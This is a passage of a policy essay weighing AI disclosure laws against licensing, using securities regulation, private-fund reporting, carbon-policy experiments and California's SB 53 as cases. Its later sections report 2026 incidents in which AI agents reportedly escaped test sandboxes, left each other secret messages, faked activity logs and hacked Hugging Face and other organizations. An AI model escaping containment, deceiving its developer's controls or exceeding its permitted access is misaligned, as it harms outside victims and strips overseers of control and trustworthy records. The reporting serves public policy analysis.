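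The strongest evidence for disclosure comes from a gap in the original laws. Until 1964, a company of any size was exempt from all federal disclosure duties if its shares traded outside the exchanges and it had made no public offering since 1936. Congress then extended the duties to companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders (later 500). Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) used this change to compare companies that had to begin four kinds of disclosure, companies that already made two of them, and exchange-listed companies that already made all four.

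The sample included 240 companies in the first group and 738 in the second. The researchers matched them with listed companies of similar size and ratio of accounting value to market value, to keep general market movements from distorting the results. Between January 1963 and November 1965, while Congress debated the law and companies began to comply, shares in the first group outperformed their matches by 11.5 to 22.1 percent. The gain was worth $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion to their shareholders in 2005 dollars.

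The same researchers looked at the ten weeks around the announcement that each company had complied. Companies filed at different times because their financial years ended on different dates, so a single market event could not explain a common rise. On average, the shares gained about 3.5 percent more than expected in those weeks. Excess returns were roughly flat in the weeks before and after.

Greenstone and colleagues think disclosure made managers pay more attention to shareholders, perhaps by discouraging wasteful takeovers or excessive perks. They caution that shareholders' gains may have come at managers' expense, in which case society would have gained less or nothing. Still, the study gives good reason to think disclosure can change what companies do, as well as what outsiders know.

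None of the three studies compares disclosure with merit review. Stigler and Benston ask whether disclosure is better than leaving companies alone, and a negative answer would not show that merit review is better. The positive result for 1964 doesn't show that disclosure would have protected buyers of Kaiser-Frazer stock as well as Michigan's ban did. The studies are therefore much stronger evidence for keeping a disclosure rule than for abolishing a stricter one.

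### After Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships to hide debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more in 2000 from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Until then, auditors of public companies had mostly supervised one another.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after a scandal, made the disclosure regime considerably stricter but gave officials no power to block an investment because they considered it unwise. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for their work and can punish them. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' reports personally.

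Merit review would probably have needed better audits too. Enron's published accounts showed a successful company, so an official who relied on them would have had little reason to refuse its shares. Better audits make disclosure more useful and would also make a license more reliable. This is one reason to develop independent checks on AI companies, whatever the final regime.

### What private funds report

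After the financial crisis, Congress created something close to the reporting stage that Winter and Bullock want for AI. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required advisers to hedge funds and other private funds to report the funds' holdings and risks to the government on a confidential form, Form PF. One purpose was to help officials assess threats to the whole financial system and decide what to regulate, so the form is a fair test of disclosure meant to inform later control.

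Economists at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury used the filings to study hedge funds' positions in U.S. government bonds, which had roughly doubled in two years to about $2.4 trillion by February 2020. Borrowed money funded much of the increase. When the bond market seized up that March, the funds cut their positions sharply. Nobody could have measured this nearly as well from public data. But large hedge fund advisers filed only after each quarter had ended, so the forms were of little use during the crisis.

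Most of the rules that clearly followed from Form PF required more reporting. In 2023 the SEC required large hedge fund advisers to report certain severe losses and other signs of stress within 72 hours. The same year it restricted some of the fees and special terms in private funds, but a federal appeals court struck down those rules in 2024, holding that Congress had not given the agency the power to make them. The SEC had based them largely on its inspectors' findings, not on Form PF. A 2023 rule that sends more government bond trades through a central clearing house addresses some of the risks that the Form PF filings helped to measure, but the turmoil of March 2020 was obvious without those filings.

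In February 2024 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, expanded Form PF, partly to correct reporting errors and make filings easier to compare. These problems remained more than a decade after the first filings. The agencies have since postponed the changes four times, most recently to July 1, 2027. They acknowledge in their latest notice, *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), that officials will lack the new information if markets run into trouble before then.

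In April 2026, the SEC and CFTC proposed to collect less information. An adviser would have to file only if it managed at least $1 billion in private funds, up from $150 million, according to Taft's *SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reverse Course on Form PF Amendments*. The threshold for large hedge fund advisers would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Chmiel (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%*, reports that about 1,700 advisers would no longer file.

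This need not be a failure. Reports from small funds may have added little to officials' picture of the financial system, and a reporting duty can help show where a threshold belongs by revealing that. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the proposal would also have SEC staff review the thresholds about every five years. But an agency that can change a threshold to match the evidence can also raise it because the industry or a new administration dislikes the rule. Winter and Bullock's plan to let an agency define frontier models carries the same risk.

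### What made disclosure last

The disclosures required by the federal securities laws had users from the start. Investors can read a prospectus and refuse to buy, offer less, or sell the shares they own, and they can sue if the prospectus was false. Analysts and newspapers read the reports for people who don't. Disclosing bad news therefore hurts a company quickly, even if no official acts. Form PF is confidential, so the public cannot use it this way. If the agencies stop collecting part of it, few people outside government will notice the loss.

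The 1996 preemption clause then protected disclosure from stricter state rules. It probably reflected the success of the federal system, since Congress might not have overridden the states if investors had distrusted federal registration. But the clause stays in force even if investors lose that trust. The SEC now proposes to use the 1996 act's separate exemption for qualified purchasers to extend preemption to everything else it registers.

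An industry also grew up around the disclosure rules. Lawyers draft prospectuses, accountants audit the figures and underwriters check the claims before they sell the shares. These firms earn money from disclosure and are good at it, so they have little reason to want a second system in which an official can refuse an offering after they have finished, as the complaints from fund sponsors in 2026 suggest. Frontier AI has only the beginnings of such an industry, but every audit requirement will help it grow.

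Disclosure suits investing because the people who read about the risk are mostly the people who bear it. Someone who lost money on Kaiser-Frazer had chosen to buy the stock and could have read the prospectus first. Tern's customers could also read its report, decide that one success in fifty was no threat to them, and buy its model. But if a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, the patients may never have used it or heard of the company.

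## Whether a weak rule lowers support for a strong one

A disclosure law could hinder licensing even without a preemption clause, if voters who hear that the government now regulates AI stop asking for more. Researchers have tested this idea in experiments, mostly on environmental policy. In some, a mild measure greatly reduced support for a strict one, and in others it did not reduce support at all.

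### A carbon tax and a painless alternative

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments, mostly about two ways of cutting carbon emissions. One was a tax of $40 a ton, and the other was a default under which electricity companies would enroll households in a renewable energy plan that anyone could leave. Behavioral scientists call such a default a nudge because it steers people without forbidding or taxing anything.

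In the first experiment, the researchers asked 201 people recruited online to imagine they were policymakers. Half could enact the tax or do nothing. The others could enact the tax, the default, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 percent among people offered only the tax and 55 percent among those offered both measures, even though they could have chosen both.

The later experiments varied the wording, the policies and the participants. Two also tested a retirement policy, with automatic enrollment in a savings plan as the mild measure and a higher social security tax as the strict one. In the last three, the researchers compared people who decided on the tax first with people who decided on the mild measure first.

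| Participants compared | Strict measure | Mild measure | Support for the strict measure alone or first | Support with the mild measure offered too, or first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 70% | 55% |
| 401 | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 72% | 63% |
| 399 | Carbon tax, with its costs to households stressed | Green energy default | 46% | 38% |
| 402 | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Green energy default | 45% | 26% |
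| 400 | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | Retirement savings default | 44% | 44% |
| 409 | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 61% | 43% |
| 401 | Higher social security tax | Retirement savings default | 59% | 41% |
| 321 alumni of a public policy school | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 76% | 59% |
| 320 alumni of a public policy school | Higher social security tax | Retirement savings default | 64% | 54% |
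| 379 | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 70% | 60% |

Support for the strict measure fell in all nine comparisons where both measures addressed the same problem, though four of the falls were small enough to be plausibly due to chance. Across the climate experiments, the average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to moderate.

The retirement default did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first also did not reduce support for the green energy default, which about 86 percent of people supported either way. If opinion on AI works the same way, asking voters about a license first would not reduce support for a disclosure law.

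Expertise did little to prevent the drop in support. Just over half of the policy school's alumni had held jobs influencing public policy, yet support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points among all alumni.

The last experiment shows how to prevent this loss of support. Some participants who decided on the default first also read that it would have only a small effect on total emissions. Of these, 72 percent supported the carbon tax, slightly more than among people who decided on the tax first. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked equally well. Neither message reduced support for the default. Hagmann and his coauthors think people exaggerate what a cheap measure can do because they want to avoid an expensive one, and find it hard to keep doing so once someone has corrected them.

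Governor Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough" is the kind of correction that kept a weak rule from lowering support for a strong one. Licensing supporters who campaign for disclosure laws have good reason to repeat it, though it may be awkward to stress how little a law does while asking people to support it.

A carbon tax raises fuel and heating prices for everyone, while most of the immediate cost of an AI license would fall on a few companies. People may therefore have less reason to persuade themselves that disclosure is enough. The experiments only partly support this. Support for the tax dropped by 26 points when the researchers stressed its costs, but the default lowered support by about 8 points whether or not they stressed those costs.

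### When companies restrain themselves

Before California passed SB 53, developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked whether companies can use modest voluntary steps like these to prevent stricter laws. Their experiments examined how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Audubon, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

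Fairly modest programs made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The results for activists and officials are the most worrying for supporters of a license. Voters may know little about a policy, but activists are supposed to keep up the pressure when voters lose interest, and officials write the rules. Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined the program. Voluntary AI safety frameworks look less reassuring if one large developer refuses to publish one. A disclosure law removes that weakness by requiring all large developers to publish.

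Companies have a motive to use this effect. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) mathematically models a company, activists who can boycott it and a government that may regulate it. When a regulator is present, the company restrains itself to preempt regulation, and the activists start and continue boycotts to make regulation more likely. If the model describes AI developers, they should restrain themselves most when a strict law looks likely.

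But companies' own actions can also increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. When people learned that companies were changing their practices, some became more willing to support a law requiring the change, depending on their politics. One possible reason is that people infer from a company's announcement that the problem is real and affordable to solve. In these studies, however, the proposed law required what the companies had already agreed to do. A law making safety frameworks compulsory would do the same, but licensing would require much more.

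### An experiment before a real vote

Participants in the carbon tax experiments imagined making a decision. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, tested a similar worry before an actual Swiss referendum on a climate law in June 2023. Critics had called green investing a dangerous placebo that makes savers feel they have done their part and so distracts them from politics.

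The University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026) describes a study run about a month before the vote, in which a representative sample of 2,051 people each divided 1,000 Swiss francs between two real investment funds. Some learned that one fund was climate-friendly and saw how both funds performed on climate measures, while the rest saw only ordinary financial information. All of them then read arguments from both campaigns and could donate part of their payout to either side.

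People who had been offered the green fund gave no less to the campaign for the law. Heeb and colleagues report that they also seemed to overestimate how much good the fund did, but supported the law anyway. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), adds a similar experiment in Britain with the same result. In the combined data, offering a green fund slightly increased support for climate policy.

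This is better evidence than the carbon tax experiments in some ways, since participants could give away real money and the vote was only a few weeks away. But investing in a fund is a private purchase, so an investor can easily see it as doing a different job from a climate law. A disclosure law and a licensing law cover the same subject, so they look more like substitutes. Many Swiss voters had probably also made up their minds by the time of the survey, so a single offer in it was less likely to change their view.

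Another Swiss vote, in November 2020, was a closer parallel. The initiative would have made Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by businesses they controlled abroad. Parliament had already passed a milder law, based largely on reporting duties, that would take effect only if the initiative failed. The initiative won a narrow majority of voters but failed because it did not win a majority of cantons. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) drew on the debate over the initiative and found that companies' voluntary efforts can weaken demand for regulation.

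The reporting law then took effect, but it did not satisfy the people who wanted a stricter rule. In January 2025 they started a new initiative on corporate liability and collected more than the required 100,000 signatures within weeks. The reporting law had helped opponents defeat the 2020 initiative, but it is hard to tell whether it also reduced support for that initiative, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the milder alternative.

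### What surveys cannot show about legislatures

None of these experiments was about AI. Researchers could tell one group about a law like SB 53 before asking about a license, ask a second group only about the license, and remind a third group what the disclosure law leaves out. The results would show whether the effect of the green energy default extends to AI, but not what Congress would do.

A survey measures opinion minutes after people hear about a mild measure, while supporters of transparency-first sequencing expect years to pass before the stricter law. In that time, people may forget the first law exists, or hear about it mainly when it fails. A survey also would not capture the effect of an event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Cavers thought a mass poisoning was directly responsible for the new-drug clause of 1938, and a similar event could easily outweigh a 10- or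 15-point loss of support in a survey.

Legislators also respond to more than average opinion. They have to find time for a bill, deal with companies that oppose it and persuade a governor or president to sign it. If support falls from 70 to 55 percent, a majority is still in favor, but legislators may drop the bill if few voters care strongly about it. A committed group can also keep a bill under consideration when most people have lost interest. Malhotra and colleagues surveyed officials directly, but officials answering a survey aren't under pressure from lobbyists or an election.

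Even a real loss of support might be worth accepting if the disclosure law revealed enough. In the two-period example, lawmakers without a disclosure law would have a 0.4 chance of discovering a high risk in time and a 0.7 chance of then requiring a license, for an overall chance of 0.28. The disclosure duty imposes a burden of 2, so it is worth having only if it raises the overall chance by about 0.06, to about 0.34. If reports raised the chance of discovery to 0.8, the chance that lawmakers then required a license could fall from 0.7 to about 0.42 before disclosure became the worse choice (0.8 × 0.42 is about 0.34). If thin reports raised the chance of discovery only to 0.5, the chance of then requiring a license could fall only to about 0.68 (0.5 × 0.68 is 0.34), so almost any loss of support would make the disclosure law a mistake. The figures are invented, but they show why the quality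 of the reports matters even to someone who is mainly worried about politics.

### How an early policy can prepare the way

Surveys hold constant most of the things an early law might change. Researchers who study the history of climate policy have focused on those changes, and many are more optimistic about starting with a weak rule.

Economists have long recommended a price on carbon as the cheapest way to cut emissions. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, point out that most governments began instead with subsidies and other support for clean technology. California and the European Union did so before adopting a carbon price. The early policies made a carbon price easier to pass by making clean technology cheaper and creating businesses that wanted further cuts in emissions.

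*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) presents a general model of how earlier policies can remove the barriers to stricter ones, with examples from California and Germany. If a strict rule would cost too much, a subsidy can bring down the price of the technology it requires. If powerful industries oppose the rule, a policy can help build up industries that would support it. If the government lacks the data or staff to run it, a reporting requirement can supply them.

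Germany's support for solar power is the best-known example. From 2000 the government guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity. Manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, panels became much cheaper, and installers and panel owners became a constituency for clean energy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this a "green spiral", the political scientist Nina Kelsey's term for a cycle in which a growing clean energy industry supports stricter climate policy, which makes the industry grow further.

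The same process can also stall. Legal Planet notes that subsidies are costly, especially as the groups receiving them grow. Meckling and colleagues warn that companies may collect excessive payments and that early choices may become hard to reverse. A solar company that depends on a subsidy has a strong reason to defend it, whether or not the company supports a carbon tax.

Supporters of starting with transparency duties and adding licensing later agree with people who fear that regulation will stop at disclosure that an early rule creates groups with a stake in it. The two sides differ on whether those groups will want something stricter or continued disclosure.

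### Emissions reports and the cap

Emissions trading is the closest climate parallel to using disclosure to set a threshold. A government caps the total tons of carbon dioxide that a set of plants may emit, then issues one allowance per ton. A plant must hand in an allowance for each ton it emits, and plants can trade allowances. If the government issues too many, nobody has to cut emissions and their price collapses.

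The European Union started its emissions trading system in 2005 without reliable figures for each plant's past emissions. National governments decided how many allowances to hand out, relying heavily on companies' own estimates. A company that overstated its needs got more free allowances, and governments were reluctant to be stricter with their own industries than their neighbors were. In spring 2006, the first independently verified figures showed that plants had emitted about 4 percent less in 2005 than their allowances permitted. The price of an allowance, which had reached about €30, fell by more than half within weeks. By the end of 2007, allowances were almost worthless, partly because companies could not save them for the next phase.

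The EU then used the verified figures to set a tighter limit for 2008 to 2012, about 6.5 percent below 2005 emissions. The tighter limit helped, but the 2008 recession cut industrial output and created another surplus. By 2013 the surplus had grown to roughly two billion allowances, enough to cover about a year of emissions.

California made large polluters report their emissions before it capped them. The Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006 ordered the state's air board to require the reports, and polluters filed the first ones in 2009. Independent verifiers had to check the reports starting in 2010. The cap on emissions from power plants and factories took effect in 2013, so officials had several years of data when they set it.

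California's allowances never became worthless, but they sold at or near the legal minimum price for much of the first several years. In May 2016 the state sold only about a tenth of the current allowances it offered at auction. The price floor may therefore have mattered as much as the emissions data in keeping the allowances valuable. Officials can use reports to see what plants emitted last year, but to set a cap they also need to forecast emissions in later years.

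California's emissions reporting is a good example of a reporting duty that helped prepare a stricter rule, but the legislature had already decided to limit emissions when it ordered the reports. The 2006 act required the state to bring its emissions back to the 1990 level by 2020 and authorized a trading system to help do it. The reports were needed to work out the details. SB 53 contains no such decision about AI.

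The European case can also support starting with the stricter rule. The EU had planned 2005 to 2007 as a trial, and it got its verified data by running a weak cap before it could design a good one. Supporters of early licensing could similarly propose an AI agency that approves nearly every model at first and tightens its standards as it learns. The weak cap did little damage, but an inexperienced agency might do a great deal by refusing the wrong model or approving a dangerous one.

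Emissions reports also had the advantage of measuring what officials planned to limit. A ton of carbon dioxide counts the same whether it comes from a cement works or a power plant, but Tern's one success in fifty can't be added to another developer's result on a different test. European plants had an incentive to overstate their emissions, whereas Tern would have an incentive to understate its model's capability if lawmakers planned to require licenses for models that scored above a certain level. In both cases, the reports need independent verification before anyone uses them to set a threshold.

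### Who would gain from stricter AI rules

Subsidies won the support of solar companies by giving them money and customers. It is much less clear who would come to support a disclosure duty, since it gives AI companies paperwork.

Auditors are the most likely supporters of stronger rules. Illinois will require large developers to hire them from 2028, and each new audit requirement brings them more work. But they may prefer better disclosure to licensing, as accountants and lawyers seem to in securities law. AI auditors might support a rule that no developer may release a model without their report, but oppose having a government agency run the tests. Laboratories that specialize in testing models for dangerous abilities would have more reason to support licensing, because a developer that had to convince a regulator would buy more tests.

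Some developers might also gain from licensing. A company that already spends heavily on safeguards is at a disadvantage if its competitors do not, and a license would make them spend too. This may be one reason Anthropic asks for binding controls, alongside those Amodei gives. A license could also keep new competitors out, as Howard fears. Developers' support is therefore useful for passing a licensing law but a poor guide to what the law should contain. Developers may also withdraw that support when an agency first refuses one of their models.

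Hospitals, banks and insurers would benefit if fewer criminals could use AI to attack computer networks. That is true without a disclosure law, but good reports could show them how much they have at stake. The states' anonymized annual summaries may not be detailed enough for that. An insurer would want to know which models criminals had used and how often, so it could charge exposed customers more.

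The officials who enforce a weak rule may push for a stronger one. The FDA's staff used what they had learned under the 1906 act to argue for more power. New York's new AI office will be able to charge large developers for its running costs, which gives it some protection from budget cuts.

These groups are small compared with the industry they would face. Clean energy companies sell a substitute for coal and gas, so their sales rise when climate rules tighten. Few companies would sell more if an agency delayed a frontier model, and most of those would be rival developers. Frontier AI and the businesses that build on it are growing fastest, and a delay would hurt many of those businesses. A disclosure law alone is therefore unlikely to start anything like the green spiral. Lawmakers who want to build support for a license would probably do better to fund independent testing as well, since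 that would create organizations with the skills and the motive to do more of it.

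## What disclosure has produced for frontier AI since 2025

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws start a year later, so only California has a record of statutory disclosure for frontier AI, and it covers eleven months. In those months, AI agents escaped from company tests and attacked other organizations, and the federal government forced one of the most capable models off the market. Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, came to support several of its ideas. As far as the public can tell, hardly any of the evidence behind these changes came from documents that SB 53 required.

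### What companies have published

The safety frameworks that companies published under SB 53 vary a great deal in quality. Bullock singles out xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, but the company's framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Competitors typically publish much more. Bullock thinks xAI still complies with the law and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

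The legislature knew this could happen. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Bullock approves of this light regulation. Readers can learn something from a thin framework by comparing it with fuller ones, and Casper and colleagues hoped such comparisons would make careless companies look bad. But xAI faces no legal consequence for looking bad, and an official designing a license would learn little from xAI's framework about how well its precautions work.

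SB 53 also lets a developer weaken or abandon its promises as long as it publishes its reasons, and the state cannot object to the change. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies handle risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done this with promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

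Some of the most useful information is not made public. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 mean that the public reports no longer cover assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the state gets a confidential summary instead. The agents that attacked outside organizations in 2026 were running in the companies' own tests, so the public reports could leave out the activity that turned out to be dangerous.

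The public also doesn't know whether any company has filed an incident report. The statute exempts such reports from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the state has yet to publish its first annual summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at an August 10 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the news site Mission Local.

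### The attack on Hugging Face

The August hearing concerned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. KQED reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network, and reached the internet. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers to their test and broke in with stolen credentials. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

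OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. SB 53 did not require either company's announcement.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It didn't kill or injure anyone. The category that fits best is deception of a developer's controls, since the agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the statute excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer might argue that the exclusion shouldn't apply because OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not concealment, but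 the state evidently reads the law differently.

An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack. The California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, so a developer has to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt.

Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, the public would not have learned of it sooner. The 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so OpenAI would have had until August 4 to tell the state what it disclosed publicly on July 21. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and the state now alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A broader duty to report even escapes that hurt nobody might have alerted officials to those signs by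 June. But OpenAI would first have had to recognize them as signs of an escape, and the officials could not have ordered it to stop testing.

Other incidents took longer to come out. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

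| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Breaches of three organizations by Anthropic's models | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Hijacking of a German website by agents tied to OpenAI | May | September | Reuters |

Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover the other breaches either. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to containment failures, and that silence from Meta and others didn't mean they had none. Meta disclosed incidents within weeks. Ranking the companies by their number of admissions would therefore have measured their candor rather than their safety.

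On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This goes further than SB 53, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI can withdraw it.

### Investigators and a lawsuit

Much of what the public knows about how the agents behaved comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate under its conditions. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their report was therefore a good account of the agents' behavior, but it did not audit the company. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, though an auditor checking compliance once a year might easily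 have missed an unknown flaw in a service for fetching software.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had legal powers that the researchers lacked. He announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On November 16 he filed the first state lawsuit over the attacks. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

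Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which may partly explain his choice of law. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major developer has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

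Published safety promises matter in a case like this because a prosecutor can call a promise misleading only if the company made one. If Bonta relies on documents that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish, that law will have helped his case even though he sued under other laws. The suit may also lead other developers to promise less and to write frameworks more like xAI's.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had not seen that figure in any disclosure. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding details of those incidents and answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI would presumably dispute that description. But if officials with subpoena power and a large public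 scandal behind them can't get a full list of incidents, officials who merely wait for reports are unlikely to do better.

### Who reads the reports

Advocates of requiring disclosure before licensing expect officials to learn from what companies send them. In California, those officials work for the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters. According to the California Senate Budget Committee, the agency coordinates emergency response and recovery, gives out grants to help crime victims, and oversees the state's cybersecurity center. The governor's budget includes about $3 billion for the whole agency, but that figure doesn't show how many of its staff can evaluate a frontier model.

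The office was not fully prepared when the law took effect. In February 2026 it still had not released an official reporting system, and companies had to use the contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. It now takes confidential submissions through the cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Snow's testimony shows that the office can apply a legal definition to an event. Judging whether a developer's tests are any good takes different skills, and SB 53 does not require the office to do it.

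Bonta's office has built up more visible expertise. In February he said it was "beefing up" its in-house knowledge through an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Nine months later, eight of his lawyers put their names to the OpenAI complaint. Their expertise would be useful to the state if it someday has to defend a refused license in court. But the lawyers gained their experience from an investigation and a lawsuit that California could have pursued without SB 53.

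New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has no record to judge yet. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a New York financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department could. He is more worried about Illinois, where the statute requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write them. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble.

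CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, would be the obvious place to build expertise, but it has much less money than its British counterpart. A bigger budget might not be enough, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The president's June order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating models' offensive hacking abilities. The agency has deep expertise, but it works in secret, so state officials and outside researchers may learn little from its tests.

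Officials also need access to the companies, but so far they have mostly had to request it. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, with little success. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government, so the state's disclosure law could also inform federal officials, though not about incidents that companies don't have to report.

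### From Mythos to the White House accord

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to a few dozen security vendors and technology companies and to the federal government. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. SB 53 may have required a transparency report once outside companies were using the model, but it did not require Anthropic to withhold the model or warn the public about it.

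According to Bullock, the Trump administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. After the Mythos announcement, senior officials talked about balancing innovation with safety and even considered FDA-style mandatory licensing. On June 2 the president signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before release. The order disclaims any mandatory license.

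Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, the newly released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with added safeguards for the public. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no way to block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer.

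The directive seems to have begun with a private warning from Amazon's chief executive, who had raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic said officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that other models on the market carried the same risks, and that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. On June 26 the government let a vetted group use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, after Fable 5 had been off the market for 18 days.

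OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after the government asked it not to release the model more widely. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials toward a general release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. In early August the administration reportedly finished its detailed framework for voluntary reviews, but did not publish it.

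The summer's attacks then brought calls for tighter control, some from within the industry. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei urged developers to slow down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". On September 29 he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says the executives were endorsing self-regulation over government oversight.

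In less than four months, federal policy went from voluntary review to a forced withdrawal and back to a voluntary agreement. None of this depended on a state disclosure law. A company's own announcement started the process, and a private warning led to the directive. The government's direct experience of the models may also have mattered. Anthropic had given it an early look at them, and Reuters reported in late June that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems.

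### Whether a license has already arrived

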